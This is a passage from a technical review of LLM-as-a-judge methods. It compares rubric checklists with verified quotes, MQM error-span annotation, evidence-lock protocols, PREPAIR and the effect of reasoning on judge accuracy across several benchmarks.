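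Autorubric makes a separate call for each criterion, so that the judge's opinion on one doesn't affect its verdict on another. Each reply contains a verdict and a one- or two-sentence explanation that cites evidence, but again no program verifies the citation. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that such explanations may be rationalisations written to fit the verdict.

Gemini 3 Flash agreed with human graders on 78.0% of 819 decisions about university students' chemistry answers, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. Those criteria were concrete, while a benchmark of AI-written research reports used harder ones. On that benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on 27.9% of criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those that called for depth or a list of items. Perhaps two judges agree more easily when they can point to the passage that meets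 a criterion, although critical analysis is harder to judge for other reasons too.

### How RULERS scores an essay

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RULERS*, combine a checklist with quotes that a program verifies. Their method works in six steps.

1. A model converts the official rubric into a fixed specification. For ASAP 2.0, a set of school essays scored from 1 to 6, this contains four traits (position, evidence, organisation and language) and 20 checklist items.
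2. The program locks the specification by computing a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Every essay gets exactly the same version.
3. The program splits the essay into numbered sentences and paragraphs.
4. The judge rates each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and supplies two quotes per trait with their sentence numbers.
5. The program checks the quotes and computes a score for each trait.
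6. A statistical model fitted to 200 human scores converts the trait scores into a final score.

The formula for trait $k$ is

$$s_k = \operatorname{clamp}_{[1,S]}\big(\operatorname{round}(1 + (S-1)\,\mu_k)\big)$$

Here $S$ is the top of the scale and $\mu_k$ is the average of the trait's item ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1. The clamp keeps the result between 1 and $S$. The judge doesn't choose the trait score directly. For example, if a trait has five items rated 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, they total 6 out of a possible 10, so $\mu_k$ is 0.6 and the trait score is 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.

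In the method as first published, a trait with too few valid quotes couldn't receive a high score, whatever its ratings were. This stopped the judge from praising an essay without support, but it also meant a student could lose marks because the judge copied a quote inaccurately. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that strict matching can reject valid evidence over formatting differences and unfairly lower a score.

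Spelling mistakes make copying harder. A student in the worked example wrote "oppurtunity of a lifetime", and the judge had to reproduce the error for its quote to be accepted, which it did. For the item about putting reasons in a coherent order, the same judge quoted a sentence in which the student offers "a few different reasons" for joining a programme. The quote passed the check, though it shows only that the student promised some reasons.

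A later version of the method assigns a type of evidence to each item when it writes the specification:

| Kind of item | Example | Required evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Local | A clear position, a grammar error | A quote from one sentence |
| Passage | Coherence, development of an argument | A paragraph, with a supporting quote |
| Whole text | Tone, overall flow | A short diagnosis, with sample passages |
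| Weakly groundable | Subjective preference | Lower confidence, or a flag for human review |

This is a sensible way to handle unquotable criteria, but the sorting isn't stable. When GPT-4o converted the same summary rubric three times, the number of local items averaged 11.7 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Locking a specification guarantees that every essay faces the same one, but a second attempt at the conversion could have produced a quite different specification.

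The final step has two parts. A regression combines the trait scores with other signals into one continuous score, $z$. The program then replaces that score with the human score of the same rank:

$$g(z) = F_{\text{human}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{model}}(z)\big)$$

$F_{\text{model}}(z)$ is the share of the model's scores at or below $z$, and the inverse of $F_{\text{human}}$ gives the human score with the same share at or below it. For example, an essay that the model scores higher than 70% of the others gets the score that is higher than 70% of the human scores. If the judge is uniformly harsh, this removes the harshness without changing the order of the essays.

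### Whether the quotes come first

The prompt in the paper's appendix has the judge rate all the checklist items and then extract the quotes. In the sample output, each quote instead comes directly after its own rating. By the conditioning argument, a quote can't inform a rating that the judge has already written. In the sample's layout, the quote for one item could at most affect the ratings of later items.

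RULERS therefore tests whether demanding and verifying evidence helps, but not whether gathering it before deciding does. The demand can still affect a rating, since the judge reads in advance that a rating of 2 needs clear positive support. This resembles the score-then-explanation prompt that worked well for Chiang and Lee. Moving the quotes ahead of the ratings may not help much, as there is some evidence that asking for evidence and a score in one call barely changes agreement with humans.

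### How much the quotes add

Hong and colleagues ran their method with and without the evidence requirement, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They also tested CheckEval and a single prompt containing the whole rubric. They applied the same kind of calibration to all the methods, using 200 human scores. The table gives quadratically weighted kappa with the human scores, and the last column is the standard error of the full method's result.

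| Texts | Single prompt | CheckEval | RULERS without evidence | Full RULERS | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, school essays | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.683 | 0.708 | 0.006 |
| SummHF, summaries | 0.366 | 0.389 | 0.374 | 0.398 | 0.031 |
| DREsS, essays by learners of English | 0.345 | 0.328 | 0.509 | 0.529 | 0.020 |
| WebNLG, text generated from data | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.561 | 0.614 | 0.029 |

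Removing the evidence lowered agreement on all four datasets, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if the evidence made no difference. The drop on ASAP 2.0 is 0.025, about four times the standard error, so the choice of test essays is unlikely to explain it. Small differences are easier to detect on that dataset because it has 7,421 test essays. The drops on the other three are between 0.8 and 1.8 standard errors, so none would be convincing alone. The standard errors leave out the variation between specifications, which could be large given how much the item types shifted from one conversion to the next.

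An earlier version of the paper, also using GPT-4o-mini, reported drops of 0.037 on ASAP 2.0, 0.009 on SummHF and 0.051 on DREsS. The direction is the same, but the drop for learners' essays was more than twice as large. That experiment switched off both the verification and the cap on unsupported scores, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Removing the calibration step had a much larger effect, cutting kappa on ASAP 2.0 from 0.728 to 0.264. This evidence suggests that a developer with 200 human scores to spare should calibrate before working on quotes.

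Essay length, rather than quotes, may explain RULERS's large lead over the other methods on essays. In the worked example, the inputs to RULERS's calibration include the length of the essay, while the other methods' calibration used only their final scores. Longer school essays tend to receive higher marks, so including length gives the regression an advantage that doesn't depend on the judge. The comparison with and without evidence is fairer, as long as both versions kept the length.

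On summaries and generated text, RULERS beat CheckEval by 0.009 and 0.031, differences of about one standard error or less. With only 50 human scores for calibration, CheckEval was ahead on both (0.324 to 0.281 and 0.606 to 0.582). CheckEval also used fewer tokens, about 1,250 per school essay compared with 4,810 for RULERS. It did little better than the single prompt, which fits Dev and colleagues' finding that breaking up a rubric seldom helps.

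The better argument for spending extra tokens on quotes is that they make scores easier to audit. A teacher who disputes a score can go straight to the quoted sentence, which is useful even if average agreement hardly changes.

### Error spans in machine translation

Translation researchers have used this kind of evidence for longer than most. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional annotators mark each error in a translation and label its category and severity. These errors determine the score, so nobody has to choose an overall number.

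Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *GEMBA-MQM*, had GPT-4 do the annotators' job. The prompt contains the source, the translation, the error categories, definitions of three severities and three worked examples that stay the same for every language pair. AutoMQM, another method from 2023, used Google's PaLM-2 and took its examples from human annotations, which limited its tests to two language pairs. In EAPrompt, a closely related method, the weights for combining the errors are 25, 5 and 1:

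$$\text{penalty} = 25\,n_{\text{critical}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}} + n_{\text{minor}}$$

Each $n$ is the number of errors of that severity. A translation with one major and two minor errors has a penalty of 7.

Severity greatly affects the score in this formula, and no string check can verify it. Suppose a German version of the clinic notice ends "Auch die Notfallnummer ist geschlossen", meaning that the urgent line is closed too. The judge correctly marks the span "geschlossen" as a mistranslation. GEMBA-MQM's prompt defines a critical error as one that "inhibits comprehension" and a minor error as one that neither disrupts the flow nor hinders comprehension. The German sentence is fluent and easy to understand, so a judge applying these definitions literally could call the error minor, for a penalty of 1, while a judge considering the effect on patients would call it critical, for a penalty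 of 25.

At the 2023 WMT evaluation, an annual competition for translation metrics, GEMBA-MQM ranked 96.5% of system pairs in the same order as the human annotators, the highest figure in the preliminary results. Listing the errors may not have been the reason. On the previous year's data, GEMBA-MQM scored 89.4% with GPT-4. The older GEMBA prompt, which asks only for a single score, was tested in two versions, one with a reference translation and one without, and these scored 87.6% and 89.8%. With GPT-3.5, GEMBA-MQM scored 86.5%, and the two versions of the older prompt scored 86.5% and 86.9%.

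The paper also has an example of a quoted span that appears in the translation but isn't an error. GPT marked "euros" as a currency mistake in "Admission to the monument is 16.50 Euros", a correct translation from Czech. A check that ignores capitals would pass this span. Complaints about formatting conventions like currency made up 32% of all the errors that GPT-3.5 marked with that prompt. When Kocmi and Federmann removed the category, about half of those errors reappeared under other names.

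*Beyond Prompts* (2026) compares the error spans that LLM judges mark with those marked by human annotators. GEMBA-MQM found 19.9% of all the errors the annotators had marked and 39.6% of the severe ones, and 42.1% of the spans it marked matched a human one. A newer method, MQM-AE, did slightly better, finding 22.2% of all errors and 42.9% of the severe ones. Given two translations of the same text, GEMBA-MQM picked the one with the better human score 60.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

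A judge that misses four errors in five can still rank systems well if it misses errors at a similar rate for every system, because each system's score is an average over hundreds or thousands of segments. The same judge may be of little use to an editor who wants to know what is wrong with one paragraph.

Human annotators disagree about spans too, so some of the "missed" errors are matters of opinion. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) measures overlap by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of marked spans that are right. Two rounds of human annotation had an F1 of 0.36 with each other, while four models scored 0.23 to 0.33 against the humans. On major errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the humans more than the humans agreed with each other (0.24 versus 0.20). The humans seldom agreed even on which segments had no errors (F1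 of 0.18).

Deciding what counts as a match is part of the difficulty. An annotator might mark one word while the judge marks the whole phrase around it. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), which uses GPT-5.2 and three other models as annotators, counts overlapping characters and gives only partial credit when the severities differ. This is fairer than requiring identical spans, but, as described above, a judge can gain overlap by marking more text.

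Models also tend to be too critical. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) reports this for Chinese-to-English translations. Prompting for severity on a scale and computing the score from that brought the scores closer to human judgments. A judge can be too critical and still miss most errors if it marks harmless phrases and overlooks real mistakes, even when every span it marks is quoted exactly.

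### Judges that cite an agent's actions

An agent's record can run to hundreds of messages and tool calls, which makes a free-form explanation of its score especially hard to check. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents help a simulated user over seven to ten days, partly by doing useful work that nobody asked for. Two judges, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, score each run. The researchers accept the judges' scores for the quality and timing of the work only after checking that the cited tool calls and quotes appear in the record.

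The quality judge's prompt requires one or two short quotes for any score above zero, copied exactly and given with the identifier of the call they came from. The quotes must be short so that the judge can't copy large parts of the record. Quotes from the answer key don't count, because the judge can see the key, and a check that searched the whole prompt would accept a quote from it as proof of something the agent never did. The prompt also forbids the judge from treating matching keywords as correctness.

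A score of zero needs no quote. This is reasonable when work is missing, since there is nothing to cite, but it also means the program will accept a zero from a judge that overlooked a useful action. For timing, the prompt avoids part of this problem by giving an agent credit for postponing a task only if it does so explicitly.

The two judges both had to cite real evidence, but they still drew different conclusions from it when scoring 2,070 runs. Their scores correlated at 0.92 on whether the work was correct and grounded in what the agent had seen, but Gemini's averaged 0.60 and Qwen's 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini judged that the agent had dealt with the urgent task first in 57.4% of cases, compared with 31.3% for Qwen. They agreed on 73.3% of these decisions, with a kappa of 0.49.

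The gap in level between the two judges' scores hardly affected how they ranked the agent configurations. Their quality scores, averaged over all runs of each configuration, had a rank correlation of 0.999. That figure is somewhat inflated because the quality score includes rule-based checks that are identical for both judges.

The judges also rated a third measure, how far a user would trust the agent. They had to support these ratings with evidence from the record, but quotes were checked only for quality and timing. The two judges' trust ratings had a correlation of 0.89 and differed by an average of 0.13 points on a five-point scale, a smaller gap than for the checked quality scores. The questions are too different for a fair comparison, but there is no sign here that verifying quotes brings two judges onto the same scale. Oh and colleagues average the two judges' scores, which halves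 the effect of either one's leniency but doesn't show which judge is right.

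## Judging from an evidence record instead of the full text

In the two-call version of the clinic prompt, the second call received both texts along with the checked quotes. A stricter design sends it only the notes that the first call wrote, which form an evidence record. To compare two summaries of the notice, the prompts might be:

> Call 1: List the strengths and errors of each summary, with evidence. Do not say which summary is better.
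>
> Call 2: Using only the evidence below, answer A, B or tie. [record]

The main advantage of judging from a record is a fuller audit trail than quotes alone provide, because the record contains all the evidence available to the second call. It may be half a page long instead of two long documents. Separating the calls also lets a developer change the model that gives verdicts without repeating the extraction, or have a person correct the record before the second call. Because the second call never sees the answers, their length, formatting and confident tone can influence it only through the record.

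All of this assumes that the record contains what the verdict needs.

### A test with 24,000 judgments

Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested that assumption on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Since a reasoning model may decide before it writes any visible field, the experiment controlled what each call could see. It compared four protocols:

- Standard judging used one call, which saw the task and both answers.
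- Structured judging also used one call, but the judge had to list criteria and exact evidence before its verdict.
- Evidence lock used two calls, and the verdict call saw only the record.
- Pointwise lock used three calls. Two assessed the answers separately, and the third saw only their assessments.

The data were 1,500 pairs with a human-preferred answer, 500 each from HelpSteer3, FeedbackQA and CoVal. Both models judged every pair under every protocol and in both answer orders, for a total of 24,000 judgments. The table shows agreement with the human preference and the average number of tokens Claude wrote per judgment.

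| Protocol | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.3% | 75.8% | 1,279 |
| Structured | 76.0% | 75.6% | 1,864 |
| Evidence lock | 71.7% | 70.0% | 4,183 |
| Pointwise lock | 67.3% | 69.2% | 6,825 |

Asking for evidence in the same call as the verdict made no detectable difference, but locking the evidence did. The next table gives the changes in percentage points. Only the top row's 95% intervals include zero.

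| Comparison | Claude, agreement | Claude, order inconsistency | GPT-5, agreement | GPT-5, order inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured against standard | +0.7 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Evidence lock against standard | −3.6 | +8.1 | −5.8 | +7.5 |
| Evidence lock against structured | −4.3 | +9.5 | −5.6 | +8.0 |
| Pointwise lock against standard | −8.0 | +7.7 | −6.5 | +4.4 |

Structured judging is a more informative comparison for evidence lock than standard judging, because it also asks for evidence. The paper reports that order inconsistency rose from 10.9% to 18.9% for Claude and from 8.3% to 15.9% for GPT-5, but these increases are relative to standard judging.

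Evidence lock did worse than standard judging for both models on all three datasets, by 2.4 to 7.2 points. With Claude, it also used more than twice as many tokens as structured judging.

Some of the drop in accuracy and consistency may come from ties. The human labels contain no ties, so a tie always counts as a miss, and it also counts as an inconsistency if the judge picks a winner in the other order. A judge with less information may call more ties. Sampling noise probably adds to the flips, since neither model could run at temperature 0 with reasoning on, and a locked verdict depends on two or three sampled replies instead of one.

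### The information-loss account

Singh favors the explanation that the record leaves out distinctions the verdict depends on. Suppose the urgent line is closed in summary A but open in summary B. The first call records that both summaries give the right dates and mention the urgent line. This is accurate, but the second call can't tell from it which summary is better. It could have caught the difference if it had seen the summaries.

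*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives the general form of this argument. Let $Y$ be the correct verdict, $C$ the full context and $M$ a message written from that context. The data-processing inequality states that

$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The writer of the record works only from $C$, so the record can't contain more information about the right verdict than $C$ does.

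An evidence record can still carry as much information as the full text, though. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) defines a penalty for starting from a summary, which is zero when the summary keeps everything that matters. The inequality also describes the best possible reader, while a real judge might do better with less text if the missing part was distracting. So the inequality is compatible with Singh's result but doesn't predict it.

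Suppose the second call is right 50% of the time instead of 76% whenever the record omits the decisive difference. About one record in six would then have to omit it to produce Claude's 4.3-point drop.

Information loss is clearest when the judge's input is identical for good and bad work. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in an agent's actions that left its final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the fault, and flagged the matching clean runs at exactly the same rates. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

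### Why Singh's design can't prove it

An evidence record normally keeps more than that. As Singh acknowledges, evidence lock adds a call, separates extraction from decision, freezes the record and removes the answers all at once, so any of these changes could be responsible.

The prompts differ in other ways too. In the verdict call, the judge had to weigh the evidence without seeing the task or the answers. The extraction prompt banned any statement about which answer was better, whereas the structured prompt had the judge name a decisive criterion and write a comparison. Only the structured prompt asked for "exact evidence". A useful control would keep both calls and the frozen record but include the task and the answers in the verdict call. If agreement returned to about 76%, the missing text would be the likely cause of the drop.

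*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports a similar control on a different kind of task, in which agents learn over eight successive attempts. When each new agent inherited only a 300-character note, the chain lost 19% to 48% of what a single agent gained from remembering everything. It lost nothing when each new agent inherited the complete record, so in that task changing agents did no harm by itself.

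*Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (Fernandez, 2026) studied a fact-checking chain in which the final model never sees the original claim. A critical rewrite in the middle of the chain made claims with different truth labels more alike, while passing the text through unchanged did not. But the study measured likeness by the distance between numerical representations of the texts, which isn't a measure of how much the texts reveal about the right label. A rewrite that looked for reasons to believe each claim increased this distance by 45%, although no rewrite can add information about the label.

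Singh's data give mixed support for this explanation. A separate model checked whether Claude's explanations mentioned the criterion that decided the human raters' choice. They did in 72.1% of cases under structured judging and 65.2% under evidence lock, as one would expect if the record drops decisive points, but no person verified those labels. However, both models lost less on HelpSteer3 than on CoVal, even though HelpSteer3's answer pairs are about three times as long. That is the opposite of what one would expect if long answers were simply harder to compress, though the datasets differ in many ways besides length.

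### PREPAIR and adversarial answers

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, report a much better result from splitting the task. Their method, PREPAIR, analyses each answer in a separate call and then makes a pairwise decision. They argue that a judge looking at two answers together is influenced by superficial differences, even when it identifies the real fault. In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts they read, the explanation accurately described the weaknesses.

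In one case, the instruction was to give an example of artificial intelligence. When GPT-3.5 compared the answers directly, it chose a long list of applications because it was broader. When it analysed that answer alone, it criticised the answer because the instruction called for a single example.

The main test used LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction following. In its 319 adversarial pairs, the worse answer looks polished but fails to do what the instruction asked. Another 100 pairs are ordinary. These are the accuracies in per cent, compared with a direct pairwise verdict:

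| Judge | Adversarial, direct | Adversarial, PREPAIR | Ordinary, direct | Ordinary, PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 82 | 81 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.8 | 53.6 | 87 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 70.8 | 83 | 79 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0 | 78.1 | 87 | 89 |
| GPT-4 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 95 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 86.2 | 97 | 95 |

Accuracy on adversarial pairs rose by an average of 11.1 points. (The paper's figure of 24.48% is an average of relative gains.) Nearly all of the improvement came from weak judges, and GPT-4o improved by only one pair out of 319. On ordinary pairs, accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points.

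According to the prompts in the paper's appendix, the final call on LLMBar includes the instruction and both answers, followed by the separate analyses, so PREPAIR doesn't restrict the judge to the analyses there. The adversarial data and the weakness of the judges explain PREPAIR's gain on LLMBar. Access to the answers can't explain it, because the judges also saw the answers for the ordinary pairs, where there was no gain.

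It is unclear whether visible answers protected PREPAIR from the losses in Singh's experiment. In PREPAIR's printed prompts for MT-Bench, the final call includes only the two analyses, not the answers, as in pointwise lock. The four judges tested on MT-Bench changed by +0.7, −3.1, −2.6 and +0.1 points compared with a direct verdict, far less than Singh's losses of 8.0 and 6.5 points.

Jeong and colleagues' appendix also includes a comparison method, PREPAIR*, that is very close to evidence lock. One call explains both answers without choosing between them, and the verdict prompt printed for LLMBar then contains only those explanations. PREPAIR beat PREPAIR* with five of the six judges, and the two tied when GPT-4o was the judge. Jeong and colleagues attribute PREPAIR's advantage to analyzing each answer separately, but the two methods also differ in whether the final call sees the answers,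 so the comparison can't isolate either effect.

Compared with ordinary one-call reasoning, PREPAIR* did better on adversarial pairs with all six judges, by 1.3 to 11.0 points. On ordinary pairs, both averaged 87.2%. This is the best evidence that hiding the answers can protect a judge from superficial cues, and it shows that doing so need not reduce accuracy. LLMBar tests whether an answer follows a specific instruction, which a judge can often decide from a short note, but the overall preferences in Singh's data may depend on more than a note can hold.

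In *ReIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024) independently tested PREPAIR on 25 open models, again with the answers visible in the final call. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 61.8% on adversarial pairs but fell from 66.0% to 63.8% on summaries written to specific requirements. Agreement between the two answer orders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.46 to 0.55. Separate analyses made verdicts steadier here, where the judge also saw the answers, but less steady in Singh's experiment, where the analyses replaced the answers. The models and data differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

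Including the full answers in the final prompt doesn't make up for a poor analysis, either. Another method in the same test analysed one aspect of quality at a time, then made a final call with everything in the prompt. It had the highest average accuracy of the 15 methods on MT-Bench, but only 42.3% on adversarial pairs.

### What a judge must be shown

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* instead varies how much of the source a judge sees and keeps the judged text in the prompt. On 1,100 claims, three judges had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more for a better model did not make up for leaving out the source.

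On 166 answers to questions, the judge kept 98% of its recall (the share of real errors it found) when it saw only the three source sentences nearest each claim, which made up 11% of the source. False complaints rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. They fell to 2.88 when the judge had the whole source with numbered sentences and had to cite one for each complaint. Each figure comes from a single run, but the results suggest that a short record can work if it consists of original passages chosen for each claim and the judge can still read the text it is judging.

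The judge did worse with processed evidence than with the full source. Given a written-out graph of links between claims and source sentences, it found more errors but made 5.5 times as many false complaints. Asking it to restate the source before judging a summary lowered accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, although the restatements were largely faithful. This drop may come from the extra writing rather than from lost information, because restating the rubric instead, at the same length, lowered accuracy even further.

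Adding material can also hurt. Placing a correct reference summary beside a news article lowered the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. The judge probably penalised faithful sentences that the reference didn't mention, which can also happen when grading with reference answers. Adding the reference helped for questions with one correct answer. An ideal reader would have lost nothing in either case, so the data-processing inequality is a poor guide to what belongs in a prompt.

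### Using the record without depending on it

A developer who wants an audit trail can keep a judge that reads everything and use the record to override its verdict only in clear cases. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested this on 300 claims in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* Two model calls proposed findings with quotes, and a program checked the quotes. An auditor then read the passages and decided what each quote established, without seeing what the proposer said it proved. Code derived a verdict from the accepted findings or abstained.

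With Qwen 3.5 9B in every role, the procedure was right on 164 claims, compared with 186 for a single call to the same model. It abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the single judge had gotten right. Using the procedure's verdict where it reached one and the single judge's verdict elsewhere raised the total to 195. But a majority vote over five calls to the same judge, with the passages reordered each time, got 196 right with similar compute.

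The reason to use an evidence record is therefore that it helps a human reviewer. But it could also mislead the reviewer. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which readers shown a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers shown nothing. Retrieved passages were safer, so a reviewer, like the judge, should be able to see the original text.

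## When reasoning helps: rubric, task and model

The gain from reasoning-first prompts varies across experiments. Moving the reason field ahead of the verdict added eight points in Mahmud's test on circuit code, but asking for criteria and evidence before the verdict changed almost nothing in Singh's test on human preferences. The two studies used different rubrics, tasks and models, all of which affect how much a judge gains from reasoning.

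### What a full rubric leaves for reasoning to do

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested GPT-4o on BIGGEN-Bench, which covers nine kinds of task and has hand-written criteria for each item. The full prompt contained the criteria, a description of each score from 1 to 5, and a reference answer that deserved a 5. They removed the criteria, the reference or both, and ran each version with and without written feedback before the score.

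The table gives two figures for each version. The first is the correlation between human scores and the average of five scores sampled from the judge. The second, in brackets, is Krippendorff's alpha among those five samples, which measures how consistent the judge is with itself.

| Prompt | Direct scoring | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference | 0.664 (0.912) | 0.666 (0.908) |
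| Reference only | 0.570 (0.818) | 0.591 (0.909) |
| Criteria only | 0.641 (0.910) | 0.638 (0.921) |
| Neither | 0.422 (0.833) | 0.487 (0.896) |

Reasoning made no difference to the correlation when the prompt included the criteria, but added 0.065 when it included neither the criteria nor the reference. Adding both the criteria and the reference to a direct-scoring prompt raised the correlation by 0.242, nearly four times as much. Reasoning probably helps when there are no criteria because the judge has to work out what a good answer looks like, and writing gives it room to do so. The clinic rubric, by contrast, already specifies that contradicting the notice on an important point earns a 1.

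Reasoning can also hide the harm caused by a missing rubric. When the researchers removed the criteria, direct scores became less consistent. Scores given after reasoning stayed as consistent as before, but their correlation with human scores fell from 0.666 to 0.591. A developer who monitored only consistency would therefore miss the problem when the judge reasoned first.

Averaging several direct scores can provide some of the benefit of reasoning. With the criteria removed, a single greedy score had a correlation of 0.507 without reasoning and 0.571 with it, while the average of five direct scores reached 0.570. With the full prompt, averaging raised the correlation from 0.636 to 0.664 for direct scoring and from 0.635 to 0.666 with reasoning. The average beat the median and the majority vote in every version of the prompt. Whether five direct scores cost less than one chain of reasoning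 depends mostly on the length of the prompt.

These results come from one 2024 model and a benchmark with unusually good rubrics. Many teams have one general rubric for everything, so their judges may gain more from reasoning than GPT-4o did with the full prompt. But a useful rubric needn't be long. In Yamauchi and colleagues' tests, describing only the scores 1 and 5 worked as well as describing all five.

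A judge can also write its own rubric. Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria from one pair of answers to the next, even when the question stays the same. They had the judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair, which gave it a fixed standard that a judge reasoning afresh in every call lacks. Order inconsistency fell by 16.1% in relative terms, and contradictory rankings, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, became less common.

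### Tasks with something to work out

Reasoning helps most clearly on tasks where the judge can derive or check the right answer. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from such tasks. They sampled several GPT-4o answers to hard questions with known solutions, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Both answers come from the same model, so the judge can infer little from their style about which is correct.

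The model judges each of the 350 pairs in both orders. It gets credit if it chooses the correct answer both times, or chooses it once and declares a tie the other time. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the level of random guessing, but a judge that picked an answer at random each time would score only 25%.

GPT-4o scored 50.9% when it gave a bare verdict. It scored 56.6% with a prompt that made it answer the question itself and analyse both answers first. The gain amounts to 20 pairs, and it combines the effect of reasoning with the effect of solving the problem. A later version of the paper added o3-mini, an early reasoning model with adjustable effort, using the longer prompt. These scores are now history, but the breakdown by subject is still useful:

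| Subject | Pairs | GPT-4o | o3-mini, low effort | o3-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 50.6% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Logic and reasoning | 98 | 54.1% | 69.4% | 89.8% |
| Mathematics | 56 | 75.0% | 83.9% | 87.5% |
| Coding | 42 | 59.5% | 83.3% | 100.0% |

Raising the reasoning effort from low to high gave o3-mini 36 more correct verdicts. Of these, 20 were on logic puzzles and only seven were on knowledge questions, the largest group. A judge can work through a logic puzzle using the text it is given, but reasoning can't supply a fact about law or history that the model never learned.

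DeepSeek's models show a similar pattern. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model but answers without a long chain of thought. The next table gives their accuracy in one experiment, before the researchers added anything to bias the judges.

| Material | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
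|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60% | 94% |
| Chemistry | 51% | 91% |
| Psychology | 78% | 82% |
| History | 67% | 69% |
| Human preferences, average of four datasets | 68% | 73% |

The gain is very large where the answer takes calculation and small elsewhere. Even the five-point gain on preferences is doubtful, because when the researchers measured the same baselines for another experiment, V3 scored 71% and R1 70%. The first four rows cover ten-option multiple-choice questions, which test answering more than judging. On the preference datasets, people disagree about which answer they prefer, which limits how well any judge can score.

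### Difficulty depends on the model

Whether a task is hard enough for reasoning to matter depends on the judge model. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models, whose thinking can be turned on or off. They kept the prompt the same and had the models choose between two answers from RewardBench, showing each pair in both orders. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy without thinking, then with it.

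| Category | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 44.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 → 48.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 84.2 → 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 51.5 → 70.3 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

On ordinary chat, thinking raised the smallest model's score by 19 points and the largest model's by one, because the largest was already nearly perfect. The largest model gained more on Chat Hard, which includes the adversarial LLMBar pairs, where a polished answer fails to follow the instruction. Its score rose 18.7 points, while the smallest model was still below chance with thinking on. Reasoning seems to help most when a model can do the task but would often get it wrong with a quick verdict.

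*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares Qwen3 judges of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks and finds that larger models have less to gain from reasoning because they already judge better without it.

Thinking can also turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. On Chat Hard, the 4B model got 22.5% of cases right only with thinking and 4.0% right only without it. On ordinary chat, these shares were 2.7% and 1.8%, so new errors offset about two thirds of the corrections. Jayarao and colleagues suggest using the quick mode for easy cases and thinking for difficult ones. This requires a way to recognise difficult cases before judging them.

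Other methods helped the 4B judge less. Adding a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet brought it to 70.3% on Chat Hard and 85.7% on Reasoning. Adding seven worked examples brought it to 69.4% and 79.2%, but took seven to nine times the computation. Combining several non-thinking verdicts barely improved on a single verdict.

The comparison was probably between a long chain of thought and a short explanation. The printed prompts contain the question and the answers but don't specify whether the judge should explain its verdict. Without thinking, the 4B model spent 18% as much computation on writing as on reading for ordinary chat. A bare verdict of a few tokens would take about 1%, so the judge almost certainly wrote some explanation. If so, the gain over direct scoring could be different.

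Thinking may also increase an API bill more than it increased total computation in the paper. Total computation for the 4B model rose to 1.5 to 2.5 times the baseline, but most of the baseline computation was for reading the prompt. Computation for writing rose about four to seven times, and APIs usually charge more for written tokens than for tokens read.

### Why a rubric beat thinking on safety

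Safety is the only category where a rubric clearly beat thinking. The 4B judge scored 95.3% with a rubric and thinking off, compared with 87.7% with thinking and no rubric. Jayarao and colleagues think a checklist helps here because judging safety means applying a policy.

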